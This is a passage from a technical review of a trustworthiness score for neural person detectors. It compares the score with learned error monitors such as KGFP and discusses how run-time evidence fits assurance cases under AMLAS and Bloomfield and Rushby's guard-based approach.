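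The 2018 experiments were nevertheless better designed than the Bristol ones. On the small datasets, Jiang and colleagues fitted the score on half the data in each run and evaluated it on the other half. They also ranked the predictions by each score and compared precision at each percentile, so neither method could gain by accepting fewer predictions. They found that their score's advantage over confidence shrank as they trained a network to higher accuracy. TS may have the same weakness, since its gains vanish where the accepted boxes are already mostly right.

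### Newer error detectors

Most later methods learn to recognise errors from labelled examples instead of relying on parts specified by an engineer. The closest to TS in purpose is MetaDetect, which *Choosing Supervised Post-Processing for Frozen Person Detectors* (2026) describes as its nearest precedent. It learns to separate true from false boxes using the detector's class probabilities, the box's shape and the other boxes that overlap it. A person can read these quantities, though they are less intuitive than a missing face, and the method needs no extra part detectors.

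The learned methods have a clear advantage over SS in catching people the detector missed, because they don't need a box. *LFA* (2026) trains a monitor on the detector's internal activations and labels an image as an error if the detector missed even one object in it. Earlier monitors of this type learned from an average score for each image, which could hide a single miss.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) provides the most useful figures. Its monitor, KGFP, compares the internal activations of YOLOv8 with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. Training makes the two more similar when YOLOv8 has found everyone in the image and less similar when it has missed someone. The monitor rejects an image if they differ too much. The researchers used validation images to set this limit, allowing 5 per cent false alarms,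 and then tested the monitor on 2,693 other COCO images and on six unfamiliar kinds of picture. The table gives the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted.

| Monitor | COCO | Rain, snow and fog | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| KNN | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| ViM | 65.5 | 67.3 | 34.1 | 32.4 |
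| KGFP | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

KNN and ViM measure how unusual an image is compared with the training data, much as the Thales dissimilarity measures do. On COCO they hardly improve on having no monitor, and most misses happen in ordinary pictures. KGFP does far better than both on COCO but barely better on unfamiliar images, and ViM beats it on sketches. Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that recall reaches 85 per cent on unfamiliar images too, which contradicts their own results.

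KGFP rejects whole images and doesn't locate the people the detector missed, either. Since a crowded scene is more likely to contain at least one miss, it probably rejects many images of crowds. A vehicle in a busy street would need a sensible response to each rejection. The monitor also has to run a second large network, and it can't show what in the image caused an alarm. SS is cruder but needs no training on labelled misses.

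No common test compares TS with its rivals. Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce two published error detectors for classifiers, SelfChecker and DeepInfer, and had trouble running them even on their original data. The code contained fixed values for particular models, and the two tools calculated measures with the same name in different ways. Percentages can also mislead. SelfChecker was reported to raise alarms on 60.56 per cent of wrong predictions and 2.04 per cent of correct ones. At those rates, 1,000 predictions from a classifier that is 95 per cent accurate would produce about 30 justified alarms and 19 false ones.

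Some newer work has moved away from predicting errors. *PaTAS* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) attaches an opinion to each prediction, divided into trust, distrust and uncertainty. The opinion reflects how reliable the inputs and training data were, and the researchers stress that it isn't a probability of being correct. It could flag a correct answer that rests on corrupted training data, which TS cannot detect.

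No other group appears to have published a test of TS. A vehicle that used TS as tested would have to run three part detectors as well as the main one, so the difficulty of fitting networks onto small computers would affect its use. Bristol and Thales researchers, with colleagues in Antwerp, worked on that problem. *Evaluation Metrics for DNNs Compression* (2023) introduces NetZIP, an open-source library for comparing ways of shrinking a network, and new measures of theoretical speed and overall success. The researchers tried NetZIP on image classification and object detection, using a PC and a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer.

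## Using run-time evidence in an assurance case, 2021 to 2026

An assurance case contains a claim, evidence for it, and an argument that the evidence is good enough. A typical claim is that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This example comes from *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, guidance from the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network. Hamid Asgari of Thales, who co-authored the trustworthiness score (TS), contributed to the guidance.

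The operator of a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a park, in daylight and at up to 15 mph, might claim that it is acceptably unlikely to hit a pedestrian. Nobody can test that claim directly, so engineers divide it into narrower ones: the neural network detects people in the shuttle's path, the shuttle brakes when the network detects someone, and the brakes stop the shuttle in time. Evidence for the detection claim might be a test in which the network found 970 of 1,000 people within 20 metres.

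The argument has to connect that number to the claim. It might be based on the test images coming from the park, the shuttle needing only about 8 metres to stop from 15 mph (by the Highway Code formula), and the camera getting many chances to see each person. If all the images date from summer and visitors wear long coats in winter, the result of 970 out of 1,000 is still correct but no longer supports the claim. Engineers often draw the whole case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols, with the assumptions beside the claims that depend on them.

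### AMLAS and its six stages

Researchers at the University of York published the first version of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in February 2021. It is a method for building an assurance case for one machine-learning component while developers are still working on it. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), applies all six stages to an imaginary stop-sign detector.

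| Stage | What engineers must show | Stop-sign example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Scoping | What safety requires of the component in its setting | Detect a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable targets that capture those needs | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, including in rain, fog and glare |
| 3. Data | Relevant, accurate, balanced and complete images | Remove German signs that UK roads don't have; add synthetic heavy rain |
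| 4. Learning | A suitable model and training process | Choose the candidate with the best trade-off between missed and false signs |
| 5. Verification | Success on data that the developers haven't used | Find how much fog pushes performance below 0.90 |
| 6. Deployment | Continued success in the real system | Repeat the tests after converting the network for a small computer |

Stage 1 also limits false stop signs to fewer than 1 per cent of frames, because a needless stop could cause a rear-end collision. The 95 per cent figure depends on how many chances the car gets to detect a sign. At 30 mph the car takes about six seconds to cover 80 metres, so a camera taking ten frames a second gets 60 chances, and the requirement allows three misses. Three scattered misses do little harm, but if engineers check the figure only as an average over all signs, a detector could pass while missing one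 sign in twenty in every frame. TS is prone to this kind of repeated error because a person walking away from the camera shows no face in any frame.

The stage 2 target is the weakest part of the example. Mean average precision combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes in one number, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the detector meets each requirement. Paterson and colleagues say engineers must show separately that it does, and they list the choice of precise metrics as an open question for the method.

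Run-time monitoring belongs to stage 6. While the system operates, a monitor checks the component against its safety requirements, and the system needs a way to recover if the component falls short, such as switching to another component or a more cautious mode. Engineers also have to watch for changes that make the requirements out of date. For example, when hospitals began using an AI system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis, hazards appeared that its designers had not identified, and the hazard analysis had to be reopened.

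Without labels on the road, a monitor can't measure a person detector's error rate directly, but TS is a possible substitute.

### What counts as a palm

Ghobrial and colleagues make one direct link to AMLAS in the 2023 TS paper. They propose following its guidance when building the set of images that a feature specification needs. For example, "a person shall include a palm" needs images that show what a palm is. Under AMLAS stage 3, those images would have to resemble the ones from the vehicle's own camera, at realistic distances, and the set would need consistent labels and enough examples of gloves, small hands and poor light.

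The experiment skipped this step for faces and palms by using existing detectors. Its leg images may not all show legs, so they could fail the stage 3 test for accuracy.

The sentence itself leaves out something that any human reader would add, and better images would not fix that. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022), which Eder co-authored, discusses this problem among ten challenges from a workshop in September 2021. One of its examples is a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. A program that designs the robot's controller from this rule allows for the worst case, in which walls move and hit the robot, and reports that no controller can comply, so the designers have to add that walls stay still.

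"A person shall include a palm" likewise needs the exception "unless the hands are out of view". But to apply that exception, a monitor would have to locate the hands, which is another perception problem. Accepting a box with two of the three parts is a crude workaround.

Other challenges on the list concern systems that change. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that most conventional processes assume engineers can write complete, fixed requirements before a system goes into operation. This assumption doesn't hold for a network that learns from experience, so they call for standards that allow certification to continue at run time.

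Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues outline how an assessment might work in *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023). They reviewed more than 60 papers and standards and sorted the qualities they found into eight categories: functionality, reliability, robustness, security, compatibility, usability, regulatability and ethics. Regulatability is how easily others can verify and understand the system. TS arguably helps here, because an inspector can read which parts were missing.

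In their process, regulators, developers, users and others first choose the qualities that matter for an application and rate the risk attached to each. Assessors then find suitable standards and metrics, test each quality, check whether the results agree, and present them in a form users can understand. Any quality that fails goes back to the developers, and even those that pass may need monitoring in operation.

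One method may provide enough evidence for a low-risk quality, but for a high-risk one Chance and colleagues want agreement between independent methods, such as mathematical proof and testing. If two methods examined different situations, so that their results neither agree nor conflict, the evidence counts as coming from a single source. By this standard, the TS tests on two photograph collections are one method. A simulation could be a second method if its driving assertions failed on the same errors that TS caught.

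Chance and colleagues also argue that systems that adapt in operation should be monitored at run time to make sure they don't drift into an untrustworthy state. They acknowledge that such a monitor faces the oracle problem. TS solves this problem only in part, because it needs no labels but can be wrong.

### What a trustworthiness score could support

No published assurance case appears to use TS. Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to build a related case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, which Paterson and colleagues cite as an independent test of their method.

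TS could help support a claim that the shuttle rarely brakes for people who aren't there, but it can't support a claim that the shuttle detects people who are present. The suspiciousness score (SS) could only partly support that second claim.

Either claim would need a measured rate of errors that get past both the detector and the monitor:

$$P(\text{both fail})=P(\text{detector wrong})\times P(\text{monitor misses it}\mid\text{detector wrong})$$

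Multiplying a detector's error rate by its monitor's gives the rate of undetected errors only if the two make errors independently. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 "person" boxes are false, and that the monitor also makes 50 mistakes. Multiplying the two 5 per cent error rates gives 0.25 per cent, or one undetected error in 400 boxes. But the monitor's mistakes may be concentrated in the images that confused the detector. If it accepts 20 of the false boxes and wrongly rejects 30 correct ones, its error rate is still 5 per cent, but one box in 50 is an undetected error. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that evidence "should not be pooled without considering dependence" and common causes of failure.

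Ghobrial and colleagues' precision figures are related to this rate because they measure the share of accepted boxes that are correct. However, their main result is an average gain over many thresholds, and an assurance case needs the error rate at the one threshold the shuttle will use. For SS, the main result is also a gain in precision, which doesn't give the number of people the system misses without raising an alarm.

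The tests would have to be large. If engineers see no undetected errors in $n$ independent examples, they can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about $3/n$. If they saw none in the 902 INRIA images, counting each image as one example, they could conclude with that confidence only that the rate is below about one in 300.

Even that would apply only to images like those in INRIA. An assurance case has to define the operating environment, which can involve many combinations of conditions. The stop-sign example lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. That makes 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible in practice. The TS experiment had no such list.

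The assurance case also needs to justify the threshold. Ghobrial and colleagues chose the TS threshold that gave the best F1, which treats a missed person and a false box as equally bad. For the shuttle, a missed person could mean a death, while a false box usually means a jolt. A threshold based on those hazards would probably accept more of the doubtful boxes.

### Deciding what to do after a rejection

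The Safety Critical Systems Club's guidance treats detecting a problem and responding to it as separate tasks. When an input is faulty or unlike the training data, the system might reuse the last good input, take one from another sensor, or discard the network's output. If the system has rejected a bounding box around a person, an earlier image won't help when that person has just stepped out from behind a tree. Slowing down is cautious, but frequent slowing brings back the risk of rear-end collisions.

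Changing the answer from frame to frame is also dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe the 2018 collision in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car killed a woman walking a bicycle. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept changing her label between vehicle, bicycle and others, so it never determined her path. TS could cause similar changes as a walking person's palm comes in and out of view. A system that uses TS would probably need to combine the scores over several frames, which Ghobrial and colleagues did not test.

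Retraining makes all of this evidence out of date. In the stop-sign example, even storing the network's weights at lower precision is reason to repeat the verification tests. DIRA changes the weights themselves, so it may change which false boxes the detector produces and which TS threshold suits them. It also retrains on 100 labelled samples or fewer. Testing the new network on another 100 without a failure would show only that its error rate is below about 3 per cent. A system that adapts on the road would therefore need far more labelled images to justify using the retrained network than it needed for the retraining.

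### Guarding a network with more networks

Robin Bloomfield, of City, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, would put little trust in either network. Their report, revised in June 2025, starts from the limits of testing. If engineers know only that a system has run for $n$ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another $n$ hours without failing is about even. Commercial aircraft must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take about 115,000 years.

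Aircraft engineers avoid this by understanding the design. If they are already 95 per cent confident that a system contains no faults, then $n$ hours without failure justify expecting roughly $10n$ more. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody understands how a neural network works well enough to have that prior confidence. They recommend surrounding the network with guards, simpler components that check its behaviour and can override it.

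This works well for a drone that must stay inside a permitted area. A conventional navigation system can check the drone's position and a conventional guidance system can turn it back, however badly the learned pilot flies. A car is harder to guard because the guard needs the positions of pedestrians, which usually come from a neural network.

TS fits this approach poorly. Its arithmetic is simple enough to verify, but its inputs come from three learned detectors, so the guard contains more neural networks than the system it guards. It also examines only the boxes the main detector produces. Bloomfield and Rushby would want a conventionally engineered backup behind it, such as a radar that triggers the brakes.

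Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that such backups have problems. They cite tests in which current automatic emergency braking was somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against sideways collisions at intersections. A crude backup may also brake so often that passengers won't accept it. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore see a use for less trusted safety systems that act earlier and reduce the demands on the backup. Nuclear power stations have a similar arrangement, in which one system is meant to keep the plant within safe limits and another shuts it down if the first fails.

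TS could still be defended. A palm detector is trained on different images to detect something different, so it may fail on different occasions from the main detector. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that diverse components are generally more reliable than a single one, but they object to assuming that the failures are independent. Under that assumption, two systems that each fail once in 10,000 uses would fail together once in 100 million. Some situations are hard for every detector, and no feasible test can establish full independence. But they accept that engineers can justify modest confidence in independence, and measuring the joint error rate would be a direct way to do so.

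The existing results give this defence limited support, because TS beat the baseline on F1 only with the legs detector, which shares training data with YOLOv5.

TS gives a readable reason for each rejection, which is a stronger point in its favour. An engineer who reviews 200 rejected boxes can sort them into people facing away, people behind cars, and boxes with nobody in them, and then change the specification or add a part. A monitor that outputs only a distance between activations gives the engineer much less information. The engineer still needs to check the reason, because "no palm" in the log means only that the palm detector didn't find one.

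TS may therefore be more useful for maintaining an assurance case than for making instant decisions. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in a case still hold. If a car's case includes the claim that it stays a metre away from pedestrians, frequent violations by one car may mean its sensors are dirty, while violations across the fleet suggest a fault in the design or the case. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes linking each monitor's output to the relevant claim, so that operating data can strengthen, weaken or reopen that claim.

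The framework also tracks a numerical confidence in each claim. TS isn't a probability, so it could not serve as that number, but the share of boxes it rejects could be an indicator. If the shuttle normally rejects 4 per cent of its person boxes and the figure rises to 15 per cent in November, the cause might be a dirty lens, a recent retraining or the visitors' winter coats. Engineers would then have a reason to label some new images and check whether the summer test results still apply.
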